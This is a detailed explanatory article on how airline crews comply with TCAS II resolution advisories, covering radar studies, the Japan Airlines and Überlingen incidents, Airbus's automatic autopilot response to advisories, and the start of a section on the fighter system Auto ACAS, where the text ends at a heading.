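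| Response to first RA | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method A, 16 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | counted as too weak | counted as too weak | counted as too weak | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 20% | 4% | 11% |
| *Climb RAs followed* | 22% | 21% | 14% | 30% | 21% |
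| *Descend RAs followed* | 25% | 31% | 23% | 34% | 31% |

The two methods differ most on wrong-way responses. Method A found 348 of them at eight seconds, but 315 of those were responses to level-off RAs, where a correct response can look like a wrong-way one. Method B counts a response as wrong-way only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction, and the wrong-way share drops from 34% to 1%. *TCAS Needs Your Help* (2020), a joint statement by the pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated the 34% figure and called the trend alarming before EUROCONTROL had published Method B. Michalski and Drozdowski now think Method A may overcount wrong-way responses, although they want data recorded on board aircraft to confirm it.

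*Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, from Airbus Safety First, gives a third figure, 58.7%, citing the EUROCONTROL study. This matches the Method B result for airline and cargo flights alone, 468 of 798 RAs. Most of the gap between 38% and 58.7% therefore comes from the change of method, and the rest comes from leaving out business jets and military aircraft. Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of RAs and business jet crews 40%.

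### Climbs and descents are the weak point

Allowing more time raises the overall Method A score because crews finish levelling off, but it has little effect on the score for climb and descend RAs. Crews correctly followed no more than about a third of those RAs by either method, at every time measured.

Airbus Safety First reports that airline and cargo crews followed 33.7% of climb and descend RAs correctly, responded too weakly to 44.2% and did not correctly fly the remaining 22.1%, or 42 RAs. In those 42 cases, crews made no measurable change in 29, overdid the manoeuvre in eight and went the wrong way in only five.

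The crews who did nothing seem to have decided not to respond rather than reacted slowly, but radar cannot show what they saw, heard or discussed. In the full sample, 35 crews had not responded to a climb RA after eight seconds. Four seconds later, 13 of those RAs had ended, 20 crews had still not responded and two had begun to move the wrong way. None had started to climb. Crews in level flight were the least responsive: 15 of the 22 who received a climb RA made no measurable change.

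TCAS II changed its first RA in 169 cases in the sample, and over 81% of the changes weakened it because the aircraft already had enough separation. Michalski and Drozdowski report that crews did not correctly follow more than half of the RAs that strengthened or reversed the first one. However, only six of these were of the most urgent kind, which reverses the first RA or orders crews to increase an existing climb or descent. Crews followed three of the six, but six cases are too few to support a general rate.

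### What the radar data can and cannot show about safety

The radar data give some evidence that following an RA increases separation. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. When crews followed a descend RA, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically, compared with 250 feet when crews did not respond. For climb RAs, the averages were 625 and 297 feet. In one case, the crew did not respond to a climb RA and the aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically.

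The results point in the expected direction, but the samples are tiny. Only two crews in the comparison followed a climb RA. Level-off RAs show no clear pattern, because most of those aircraft would have leveled off 1,000 feet apart anyway. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would also need to estimate how close each pair would have come without TCAS.

The measurements are also coarse. The air traffic control system updates each track every four seconds and smooths it for display, so both the time of the RA and the vertical speed are uncertain. Flight recorders would give far better data, but airlines normally keep their results private (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020, *What's Going On Up There*). IATA now recommends that airlines apply Method B to their recorded flight data, and planned to add the measure to its shared dashboard in 2025.

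More recent public figures mostly count RAs without showing how crews responded to them. The Swiss aviation office (BAZL) says in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that crews in Switzerland have reported more RAs since 2022 than in earlier years, with no further rise up to 2024. One possible reason for the increase is that more light aircraft now fly with their transponders on, so TCAS II can detect them.

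### Flights that could not receive an RA

Pilots can also switch TCAS II to TA-only mode, which gives traffic advisories (TAs) but no RAs. They may do this after an engine failure, for example, because the aircraft might not be able to climb as instructed. Other aircraft then treat theirs as if it had no TCAS and do not coordinate manoeuvres with it.

Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights over 14 days and found 696 (0.6%) in TA-only mode. They counted only periods of at least five minutes above 10,000 feet, to exclude brief and deliberate use near airports. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to miss because nearby traffic still appears on the display. Some aircraft stayed in the mode for several days, which suggests a technical fault.

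Another 1,715 flights, 1.4% of the total, had TCAS switched off, out of service or not installed. European rules generally allow an airline to fly an aircraft with broken TCAS for up to ten days, but 14 aircraft reported it out of service on every day of the two weeks.

### US crews comply at similar rates

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, studied 80,955 encounters that began with a climb or descend RA and were recorded by radars near large US airports between 2008 and 2016. They counted a crew as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Only 56% of crews did so, even though these RAs call for a much faster 1,500 feet per minute.

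In the study's statistical model, two circumstances best predicted compliance. One was whether the RA opposed the aircraft's current movement, for instance by telling a descending crew to climb. Crews complied with 29% of such RAs and with about 71% of the others. The other was an approach to parallel runways, where aircraft fly side by side and TCAS II often raises unnecessary alerts. Crews descending on these approaches complied with only 7% of the RAs that opposed their descent. Obeying would have meant abandoning the landing, often with the other aircraft in plain view. When parallel approaches are excluded, overall compliance rises to 62%.

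Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. They estimated a higher collision risk when they gave each encounter its own probability of compliance than when they gave every climb or descend RA the same average probability. The simulated pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response mattered most. A safety estimate based on average compliance can therefore be too optimistic. The 62-fold reduction in risk for two equipped aircraft is even more optimistic because it assumes that both crews follow their RAs.

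### Why pilots decline to follow an RA

EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots to find out why crews do not comply. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) drew on 3,800 responses from 90 countries and estimated that pilots do not follow about 11% of RAs. This is close to the 10% of RAs in the Method B sample where crews did nothing or went the wrong way. Pilots who respond weakly probably believe they have complied, which would explain why the survey estimate seems to conflict with the radar results.

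The most common reason pilots did not follow an RA was that they could see the other aircraft. This accounted for 45% of cases, according to the summary *TCAS RA Survey*. In another 15%, the RA ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. Nearly half of the cases occurred below 3,000 feet.

Seeing the other aircraft gives a crew only limited protection. They may be watching the wrong aircraft, or they may lose sight of the right one. The 1978 San Diego collision happened after a crew lost sight of traffic they had agreed to avoid visually. Pilots also cannot see which manoeuvre the other crew has been told to fly. In November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 continued descending after a resolution advisory (RA) to climb, and its crew later said they had kept the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS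 II had to reverse that crew's RA to a climb.

Nuisance advisories may also weaken compliance. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US RAs occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. A pilot who has had several such RAs may reasonably doubt the next one. Controllers can prevent some of these RAs. FlightGlobal reports that IFATCA advises against telling pilots to hold a fast climb or descent all the way to their assigned altitude unless necessary, because reducing the vertical speed earlier avoids many level-off RAs.

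Most pilots get little practice in real encounters. European radar data show roughly one RA per 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. Simulator training has to make up for this, but it often leaves out the less common RAs. In the survey, only about 30% of pilots regularly practised an RA that took them through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots who trained without being warned that an RA was coming tended to respond better in real flight.

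Incomplete training can lead a pilot to manoeuvre against an RA, as in a 2016 incident near Sudbury, Canada. Two Dash 8 turboprops passed 0.4 nautical miles apart at the same altitude after one captain did this. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) reports that the RA was to maintain vertical speed. The captain's airline covered only climbs, descents and their reversals in its simulator programme, so the captain had probably never practised that type of RA. The airline's procedures also permitted the manoeuvre the captain chose.

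### Is non-compliance always an error?

Pilots are sometimes right not to follow an RA. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell crews to put stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings ahead of an RA, because following the RA in those situations could cause a crash. In the survey, reasons of this kind accounted for 14% of the RAs that pilots did not follow. EUROCONTROL accepted the pilots' reasons for another 24%, including RAs that were false, very short or caused by traffic on a closely spaced runway. Pilots may therefore have been justified in about 38% of the cases where they did not follow an RA.

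The rules also differ between countries. US guidance lets a crew decline an RA if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear by sight. EUROCONTROL does not accept visual contact as a valid reason to decline one. A US crew that declines an RA on a parallel approach may therefore be following its rules, even though a European analyst would record an error.

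The US exception is reasonable for a crew that keeps to a steady approach beside an aircraft it has clearly identified. Manoeuvring against the RA is much harder to justify. If one crew stays level, the other can still create separation by following its own RA, but a crew that moves the same way as the other cancels that separation. Both the Japan Airlines near-collision and the Überlingen collision happened this way.

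### Japan Airlines, 31 January 2001

On the afternoon of 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing south-west of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. A DC-10 of the same airline was crossing its path at 37,000 feet. The two aircraft carried 677 people. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission published its report on the incident in July 2002.

At 15:54:15, an alert on the radar display warned a trainee controller of the conflict. The trainee decided to send the DC-10 down but mixed up the flight numbers, and at 15:54:27 told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. The 747 crew replied that they had the traffic in sight and began to descend.

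About eight seconds after the controller's call, both crews received RAs. The DC-10 crew followed theirs and descended. The 747 crew's RA was to climb, but the captain kept descending. He had already started down as the controller had instructed, could see the other aircraft, and had reduced thrust, which would have made a climb difficult at that altitude. The controllers tried to correct the situation but used a flight number that belonged to neither aircraft.

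At 15:54:49 the DC-10 crew received an RA to increase their descent. This would have helped if the 747 had been climbing, but both aircraft were descending. At about 15:55:11, the 747 captain pushed the nose down sharply and passed beneath the DC-10. The aircraft missed each other by roughly 135 metres, and the manoeuvre injured 100 people on board the 747.

The two aircraft were descending close together, a situation that the TCAS II software of the time handled badly, and the system did not reverse its instructions to resolve the conflict. The captain prevented a collision by manoeuvring by sight at the last second, but his earlier decision to disregard the RA had helped create the danger.

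The Japanese investigators asked ICAO to make clear that an RA takes precedence over a controller's instruction. By the time their report appeared, two aircraft had collided over Germany after a similar conflict between an RA and a controller's instruction.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the final minute in its 2004 report.

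| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | Both crews receive a traffic advisory (TA). |
| 43 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 seconds | The Tupolev crew, who are starting to descend, receive an RA to climb. The Boeing crew receive an RA to descend. |
| 34 seconds | The Boeing crew disconnect the autopilot and begin to descend. |
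| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew, who acknowledge it. |
| 22 seconds | The Boeing crew receive an RA to increase their descent. |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing crew report to the controller that they are descending because of TCAS. |
| 8 seconds | The Tupolev crew receive an RA to increase their climb. |
| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Boeing crew followed both of their RAs. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was telling them to descend. The crew followed the controller. Their airline's manual encouraged this choice by describing following the controller's instructions, along with looking out, as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two planes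 died. The BFU found that international and national rules on TCAS were also incomplete and partly contradictory.

The controller had noticed the conflict too late. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also handling a delayed Airbus on approach to another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. After his second call to the Tupolev, he believed he had solved the problem and went back to handling the Airbus. He did not know that the Boeing was also descending, as TCAS had instructed.

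TCAS II version 7.0 had a weakness in handling two aircraft descending close together, so it did not reverse the RAs. Instead it strengthened both, although the Tupolev was not climbing.

### The new rule and the new software

In November 2003, ICAO amended its procedures to require pilots to follow an RA even if a controller tells them to do something else. Under current guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL, pilots must never manoeuvre against the RA, and must tell the controller as soon as the RA requires them to depart from their clearance. The controller then stops giving that aircraft instructions until the crew report that they are returning to their clearance or ask for a new one. Meanwhile, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

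TCAS takes precedence because the controller usually has older and less complete information. The radar picture may be several seconds old, and the controller may not know which directions the two TCAS units have coordinated, so even a sensible instruction to one aircraft can conflict with the other's RA. If both crews follow their RAs, it doesn't matter whether the controller's instruction was right.

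The software took longer to change. The standard for version 7.1, which improved the reversal logic, appeared in 2008. When the new version reverses the complying crew's RA, it also gives the other crew an RA that matches their current vertical direction. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew would have received an RA to climb and the Tupolev crew one to keep descending. Version 7.1's time limits would have allowed this reversal between 26 and four seconds before the collision.

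Version 7.1 can also reverse an RA if the other aircraft has no TCAS and moves in the same vertical direction. The European Union required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015.

A reversal helps only if the crew obeys it and has enough time to do so. Some pilots have also put the controller's instructions first, despite the rule. In June 2011, a controller's error set a Germanwings Airbus A319 and a small Hahn Air jet on conflicting paths over Switzerland. The Hahn Air crew received an RA to climb but followed a clearance to descend, against their company's procedures. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers, and the investigators could not explain why they disregarded the RA.

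In a 2017 review, EUROCONTROL found that the only cockpit measure that could limit the harm after a crew failed to follow an RA correctly was equipment that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre or guides the pilot through it.

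## What changes when the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre?

With the Airbus function AP/FD TCAS and the autopilot on, the autopilot flies the RA manoeuvre unless a pilot stops it. A crew that does nothing therefore complies with the RA, whereas it would fail to comply if the RA had to be flown by hand. Computer simulations suggest that most of the safety benefit comes from this change, and much less from the autopilot's more accurate flying. In simulator experiments, however, pilots disconnected the autopilot in some of the same situations in which crews already tended not to follow RAs.

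### Why pilots had to disconnect the autopilot

On most airliners, TCAS II and the autopilot are separate systems. The autopilot does not receive the RA, so it continues to hold the altitude or vertical speed the crew selected, which may have led to the conflict. The flight director would also keep guiding the pilot along the old path. The standard procedure set out in Airbus Safety First is therefore to turn both off and fly by hand. The cockpit's vertical speed scale marks forbidden speeds in red and required ones in green, and the pilot adjusts pitch until the needle is in the green.

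In the Boeing patent *System for Previewing Vertical Speed Guidance Following an Air Traffic Conflict Alert* (2021), Rupnik, Moran and colleagues describe RAs as periods of high workload in which pilots have often followed the guidance incorrectly or too aggressively.

### From the traffic advisory to "clear of conflict"

AP/FD TCAS adds a special mode to the autopilot and flight director. The crew does not have to select it.

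| Stage | What the automation does | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory (TA) | Arms the TCAS mode and shows this on the display of autopilot modes | Calls "TCAS blue", checks that the automatic thrust control is on, and prepares to use the autopilot or fly by hand |
| Resolution advisory (RA) | Engages the mode. The autopilot flies the RA if it is on; otherwise the flight director shows how to fly it | Monitors the autopilot, takes over with flight director guidance, or returns to the standard manual procedure |
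| Clear of conflict | Heads back towards the previously selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute | Selects another mode or vertical speed to suit the controller's instructions |

For a climb or descend RA, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green band. If the RA calls for a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the autopilot climbs at 1,700. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements from the European air traffic management research programme, attributes this margin to Airbus trials in which a needle right at the edge of the green band sometimes misled pilots who were checking whether the autopilot was complying. For a level-off RA, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed of exactly zero.

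Some RAs only forbid certain vertical speeds. If the aircraft's current vertical speed is allowed, the autopilot maintains it and still levels off at the selected altitude. Otherwise, it changes the vertical speed to one that is allowed. The autopilot also continues to follow the planned route horizontally as long as the aircraft has enough performance to do that and fly the RA. If the aircraft cannot climb as fast as the RA requires, the autopilot keeps climbing as well as it can, because a weak climb is usually better than none.

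The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any point. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) advises crews to monitor the automatic response closely and fly by hand if it does not match the RA. But under the SESAR requirements, a crew that wanted to disable the automatic response in advance would have to switch TCAS II to TA-only mode and receive no RAs. This is safer than letting another aircraft coordinate a manoeuvre with a crew that does not intend to fly its part.

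An autopilot can gain more height than a pilot even if it starts no sooner. EUROCONTROL gives three acceptable combinations of maximum delay and acceleration: three seconds with 0.15 g, four with 0.20 g and five with 0.25 g. In the earlier example of two level aircraft 25 seconds from closest approach, one of which climbs, a pilot who responds after five seconds gains about 460 feet. An autopilot with the same delay and acceleration gains about 515 feet because it climbs faster, at 1,700 feet per minute. If it responds after four seconds, it gains about 545 feet.

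The autopilot can lose its advantage over a pilot when TCAS II strengthens or reverses a resolution advisory (RA). Pilots have a shorter time limit for responding to a changed RA, but the autopilot's permitted delay and acceleration are the same for every RA, so it may respond later than a pilot who meets that limit.

### Slowing down so that no RA is needed

A companion function, TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP), aims to prevent the level-off RAs that occur because TCAS II does not take into account that an aircraft is about to stop climbing or descending. ICAO recommends that crews prevent these RAs themselves by reducing vertical speed as they approach the selected altitude, but an Airbus engineer told the Flight Safety Foundation that crews do not always do so.

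If a TA occurs when the aircraft is close to its selected altitude, TCAP automatically reduces the vertical speed. The flight guidance computer begins levelling off earlier and at a lower vertical speed, or reduces the vertical speed further if the aircraft has already begun to level off. This keeps TCAS II from issuing an RA. The autopilot or flight director must be on, but the crew needs no new display or extra training. If a controller has told the crew to maintain a particular vertical speed, they may have to stop TCAP from reducing it.

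SESAR's *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS* reports that, in computer simulations, a function of this kind made an RA 30 times less likely in a level-off encounter, and 70 times less likely with extra protection against repeated TAs. The simulations showed no loss of safety.

Fewer nuisance RAs should help pilots trust those that remain, but a larger share of the remaining RAs will be hard to fly. If TCAP eliminated every level-off RA in the European radar data, climb and descend RAs, which crews follow least well, would rise from 23% to about two-thirds of all RAs. TCAP therefore does not replace AP/FD TCAS. Most aircraft with either system have both.

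### Most of the benefit comes from crews who would have done nothing

*NextGen Collision Avoidance Human Factors Research Program* (Olson, 2013) describes an encounter between an MD-88 airliner and a light aircraft. A controller had levelled the airliner 500 feet below the other aircraft, which then manoeuvred towards it. The airliner's crew did not respond to their RA, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart horizontally and six feet apart vertically. With AP/FD TCAS and the autopilot on, the airliner would have flown the avoidance manoeuvre without any action from the crew.

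SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) estimated the effect of automatic responses across European traffic, using computer models of encounters, altimeter errors and pilot responses. No live pilots took part. In the baseline, which had no automatic responses, one in five modelled crews did not respond to the RA, and the rest flew it by hand exactly as TCAS II expects. The risk ratio was 0.323, meaning TCAS II prevented about two-thirds of near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

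The researchers then gave every TCAS aircraft an automatic response and tried two assumptions about the crews who had not responded: that they all overrode the autopilot and still did not follow the RA, or that they all let the autopilot fly. The table shows the results for an acceleration of 0.25 g.

| Delay before the autopilot responds | Risk ratio if those crews override it | Risk ratio if they let it fly |
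|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.303 | 0.116 |
| 4 seconds | 0.309 | 0.125 |
| 5 seconds | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| 7 seconds | 0.386 | 0.229 |

With a four-second delay, the automatic response reduced the risk by 61% if every crew let it fly the manoeuvre, but by only 4% if the same crews as before refused to follow the RA. When half the aircraft had the function and all their crews let it do so, the reduction was 32%.

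Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Replacing the perfect manual responses in the baseline with realistic ones, some slow and weak and others excessive, raised the risk ratio only slightly, from 0.323 to 0.332. Weak responses are the most common fault in the radar data, but in this model they add much less risk than a failure to respond.

The true benefit probably lies between the two columns. Crews who would have done nothing because they were surprised or confused may well leave the autopilot on, while those who had decided against the RA may disconnect it. The baseline may also overstate the benefit by assuming that 20% of crews do not respond. The later EUROCONTROL radar study found no response to about 9% of RAs after eight seconds, and about 15% for airline and cargo crews who received a climb or descend RA.

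SESAR recommended a delay of no more than four seconds before the autopilot responds to a resolution advisory (RA). With that delay, the automatic response reduced risk in every scenario with an acceleration of at least 0.20 g, even if no more crews complied with RAs. EUROCONTROL lists a five-second delay as acceptable, but with that delay and an acceleration of 0.25 g, the risk was slightly higher than in the baseline unless at least a few more crews complied. The autopilot's slower response to strengthened and reversed RAs caused the increase.

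Automatic responses also affect air traffic control. The extra 200 feet per minute takes aircraft slightly farther from their assigned altitudes than a perfect manual response would. But the autopilot made fewer deviations of more than 550 feet than realistic manual responses did. Its shorter delays also led to fewer strengthened and reversed RAs, because the first manoeuvre was more often enough.

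The researchers also tested a version of TCAS II that issued RAs three seconds later, with an autopilot that responded in two seconds. Fewer aircraft received RAs because some conflicts resolved in the extra time. Some of the other automatic settings were slightly safer, but SESAR considered this one promising because it disrupted traffic less. A crew flying by hand would need the earlier warning, so the change would suit only aircraft with a reliably fast automatic response.

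### When pilots take over

These simulations used mathematical models of pilots, so they could not show why a real pilot might disconnect the autopilot. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied this with airline pilots in a flight simulator linked to simulated air traffic control. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) describe the set-up for the series of experiments in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. A controller directed each pilot's aircraft in a busy stream of arrivals to Dallas-Fort Worth, and the researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement about the traffic.

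Olson reports that in the experiment with automatic responses, pilots left the autopilot on in 83% of encounters and most considered the function acceptable. Pritchett reports in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (2014) that pilots who disconnected it had generally received confusing guidance from the RA and conflicting instructions from the controller. Conflicting instructions from a controller also contributed to the Überlingen collision.

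In the simulator tests reported in *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016), automatic execution appeared to improve compliance overall, but pilots disengaged it in some of the situations where pilots flying by hand had historically failed to comply. This makes it hard to accept the most optimistic SESAR assumption, that every crew lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

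Pritchett and Fleming found that the automatic response increased the number of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climb RAs, in which the aircraft climbs through the intruder's altitude. This manoeuvre may look wrong to a pilot because it first brings the two aircraft closer together vertically. Most pilots also do not practise it regularly. A pilot who takes over halfway through could stop the aircraft near the altitude it needs to cross.

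The experiments also showed that, after the danger had passed, pilots had trouble remembering which modes they had been using and which instructions still applied. Before an RA, the autopilot may be following a speed or altitude restriction from the controller. AP/FD TCAS replaces the vertical part of that programme, and afterwards heads for the selected altitude at a fixed rate. The crew might therefore avoid the other aircraft correctly and then break their clearance on the way back.

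Training can also improve compliance. In a separate Georgia Tech experiment, a 45-minute session based on the mistakes researchers had observed significantly improved compliance and reduced aggressive manoeuvres. Training costs far less than new equipment, but the simulator result does not show that the improvement would last until a pilot's next real RA, perhaps eight years later.

The main figure from airline service comes from the manufacturer, Airbus, which analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. In the simulator, where pilots met a range of traffic conditions and types of RA, the figure was 83%. Airbus takes the airline result as evidence that crews trust the function.

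The 91% may be based on a small number of RAs, about 160 if the flights averaged eight hours and RAs were as frequent as in the European radar data. It also does not show in how many of the remaining 9% the crew followed the RA by hand, or what the same crews would have done without the function. Still, the result makes it unlikely that crews routinely disconnect the autopilot when an RA appears, the assumption that would have removed most of the benefit.

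### Three objections

The first concern is that pilots will lose the skill to fly an RA by hand. Few get much real practice now, and with AP/FD TCAS most would get even less, yet they would still have to fly manually when the automation failed. Airbus replies that crews should train both with and without the function. It cites international training programmes that recommend TCAS practice at least once every three years, which is a long interval for a response that has to begin within seconds. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* requires that the pilot be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand with flight director guidance. That guidance makes manual flying easier, but it does not prepare a pilot for an aircraft on which the TCAS mode is unavailable.

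Mixed fleets are a related problem, because a pilot may fly an aircraft with the function one day and one without it the next, and the correct response to an RA differs. Airbus says this need not prevent an airline from using the function. Crews can check the aircraft's configuration before departure, and if a TA occurs, the display shows whether the TCAS mode has armed. Flying by hand when the autopilot could have flown the manoeuvre is safe if the pilot flies correctly, but if the crew leaves an ordinary autopilot on, the aircraft does not follow the RA. The check at the TA is therefore essential, and the crew may have only about 15 seconds to make it before the RA.

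The third objection is that the autopilot will also follow a bad RA. Rupnik and colleagues argue that an automatic response can cause needless deviations when an alert is false or the other aircraft poses no threat. Their design shows the pilot the proposed vertical speed and waits for approval before flying it. An airline could instead configure the system to respond without approval, and the pilot could not change that setting. The display would also show which autopilot modes would resume after the manoeuvre, which addresses the confusion seen at Georgia Tech.

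Waiting for the pilot's approval protects against some bad RAs, but a crew that is surprised and does nothing would again fail to comply. In the simulations, most of the benefit came from automating the response for such crews. The FAA also warns that pilots may be unable to tell in real time whether an RA reflects a genuine threat. On the evidence so far, an automatic response that the pilot can cancel is better for airliners, provided that false RAs remain rare.

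### Which aircraft have these functions

Airbus fits both functions to all its new airliners, but many older ones lack them.

| Aircraft | AP/FD TCAS as standard | TCAP as standard |
|---|---|---|
| A350 | All | All |
| A380 | All | Delivered since July 2013 |
| A330 | Built since April 2012 | Built since October 2017, or February 2016 with Rolls-Royce engines |
| A320 family | Built since February 2017 | Built since early 2021 |

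In September 2021, AP/FD TCAS was active on 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft in service. EUROCONTROL still cited these figures in April 2025. The share has probably risen since then, because every new aircraft has the function. Airlines could raise it faster by updating older aircraft, some of which only need the function activated. AP/FD TCAS is not available for the A340.

It is less clear whether other manufacturers' airliners can fly the manoeuvre automatically. The Boeing patent shows that the company has designed an automatic response, but not that any of its airliners has one. The FAA's 2024 guidance mentions that some autoflight systems can respond to RAs automatically, but doesn't list the aircraft that have them. Industry standards for linking an autopilot to TCAS exist, and SESAR wrote its requirements so that manufacturers other than Airbus could adopt the idea.

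The move to ACAS X is a further obstacle because, as of April 2025, neither AP/FD TCAS nor TCAP was available on aircraft with ACAS Xa. An airline that replaced TCAS II at that point would have gained better advice and fewer nuisance alerts, but its pilots would have had to fly every RA by hand.

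## When does a fighter's automation take control from its pilot?

Auto ACAS, an experimental US fighter system, takes control only when the pilot no longer has time to prevent a collision. It then makes a forceful escape manoeuvre, usually lasting two or three seconds. The US Air Force tested a first version in 2003 and a redesigned one from about 2012, and by 2017 had combined it with a system that prevents crashes into the ground. But as of July 2025, neither the F-16 nor the F-35 had the air-to-air part in service, largely because fighters lack a radio link fast and secure enough to coordinate their escapes.

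### Why a warning is little use to a fighter pilot

Mid-air collision is the second leading cause of death in fighter and attack aircraft (Mapes, 2017, *Fighter/Attack Midair Collision Prevention with the Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). In its account of the first Auto ACAS tests, Flight International reported 41 mid-air collisions that killed 89 people between 1993 and 2002. Most of the US Air Force's collisions happen in training, where pilots fly close to each other on purpose. Typical rules for air combat practice let them fly as close as 500 feet to another aircraft.

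A fighter overtaking another by 90 knots closes the gap by 152 feet per second, or 760 feet in the five seconds that TCAS II allows a pilot to respond. A warning would have to come when the aircraft were farther apart than that, to leave time for the manoeuvre as well, so the pilot would hear it during an attack that the rules allow. Two fighters meeting head-on at 450 knots each would close 7,600 feet in the same five seconds.

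A fighter's path is also harder to predict than an airliner's. An airliner often holds a steady course for half a minute, but a pilot in a practice dogfight may point straight at another aircraft and turn away a second later. A system that projected flight paths far ahead would falsely predict a collision in many of these moments.

Steve Markman, who directed flight tests at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system* that warnings work for transport aircraft that keep far apart, but not for fighter pilots who have to manoeuvre aggressively near others. Auto ACAS takes control only "after the pilot missed his last chance to avoid a collision".

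Engineers considered connecting TCAS to a fighter's flight controls. *A System to Prevent Mid Air Collisions* (Swihart, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons for rejecting the idea. TCAS works over distances that would rule out close formation flying. Its designers also built it to advise a pilot, whereas software that moves the controls needs much more testing than other aircraft software and usually needs backup hardware.

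The pilot still gets a brief cue before the automation takes control. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Completes Integrated Collision Avoidance Tests* describes chevrons that appear at the top and bottom of the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, and move towards each other. The automatic manoeuvre begins when they meet. An alert pilot can turn away before then, but the system does not rely on this.

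### Preventing collisions comes third

Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, list three requirements for Auto ACAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means that an automatic manoeuvre must not damage the aircraft, and the second that it must not get in the way of the pilot's mission. The system has to prevent collisions only as far as those two requirements allow. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, report the same order for Auto GCAS, a related system that pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground.

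Preventing collisions is the system's main purpose, but it comes last in the order of priorities. Turner and colleagues argue that partial protection that pilots accept is better than full protection that they reject. Suppose a system could prevent every collision but annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off for half of their training. It would prevent about half of the collisions, fewer than a system that stayed on and prevented 80%.

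Test pilots had the same concern. In *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing* (Mowry, 2013), project pilot James Hayes asks whether unwanted activations would lead the average pilot to turn the system off. The argument depends on how much pilots will tolerate, which no one could measure for an air-to-air system that had never been in service. Experience with TCAS II gives the argument some support, because unneeded RAs are probably one reason airline crews ignore other RAs.

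The later the manoeuvre starts, however, the less separation it creates. Turner and colleagues set the limits on its timing using the 500-foot training rule. The manoeuvre should start late enough that the aircraft pass less than 500 feet apart, because an earlier start would interrupt legitimate training. It must also start early enough to allow for the size of the aircraft and for errors in the system's measurements and predictions.

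The "do no harm" requirement also affects the hardware. A fighter's flight control computers usually come in sets of three or four, so that the others can outvote one that fails. Auto ACAS is an extra system connected to them, and a fault in it could in principle cause a violent manoeuvre. Swihart and colleagues describe several ways to connect a single unit safely. For example, the flight control computers can give it a calculation to complete or check for a coded message from it at fixed intervals. If the navigation unit fails during a manoeuvre, the flight control gyroscopes can replace it for the few seconds needed.

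### How Auto ACAS chooses an escape

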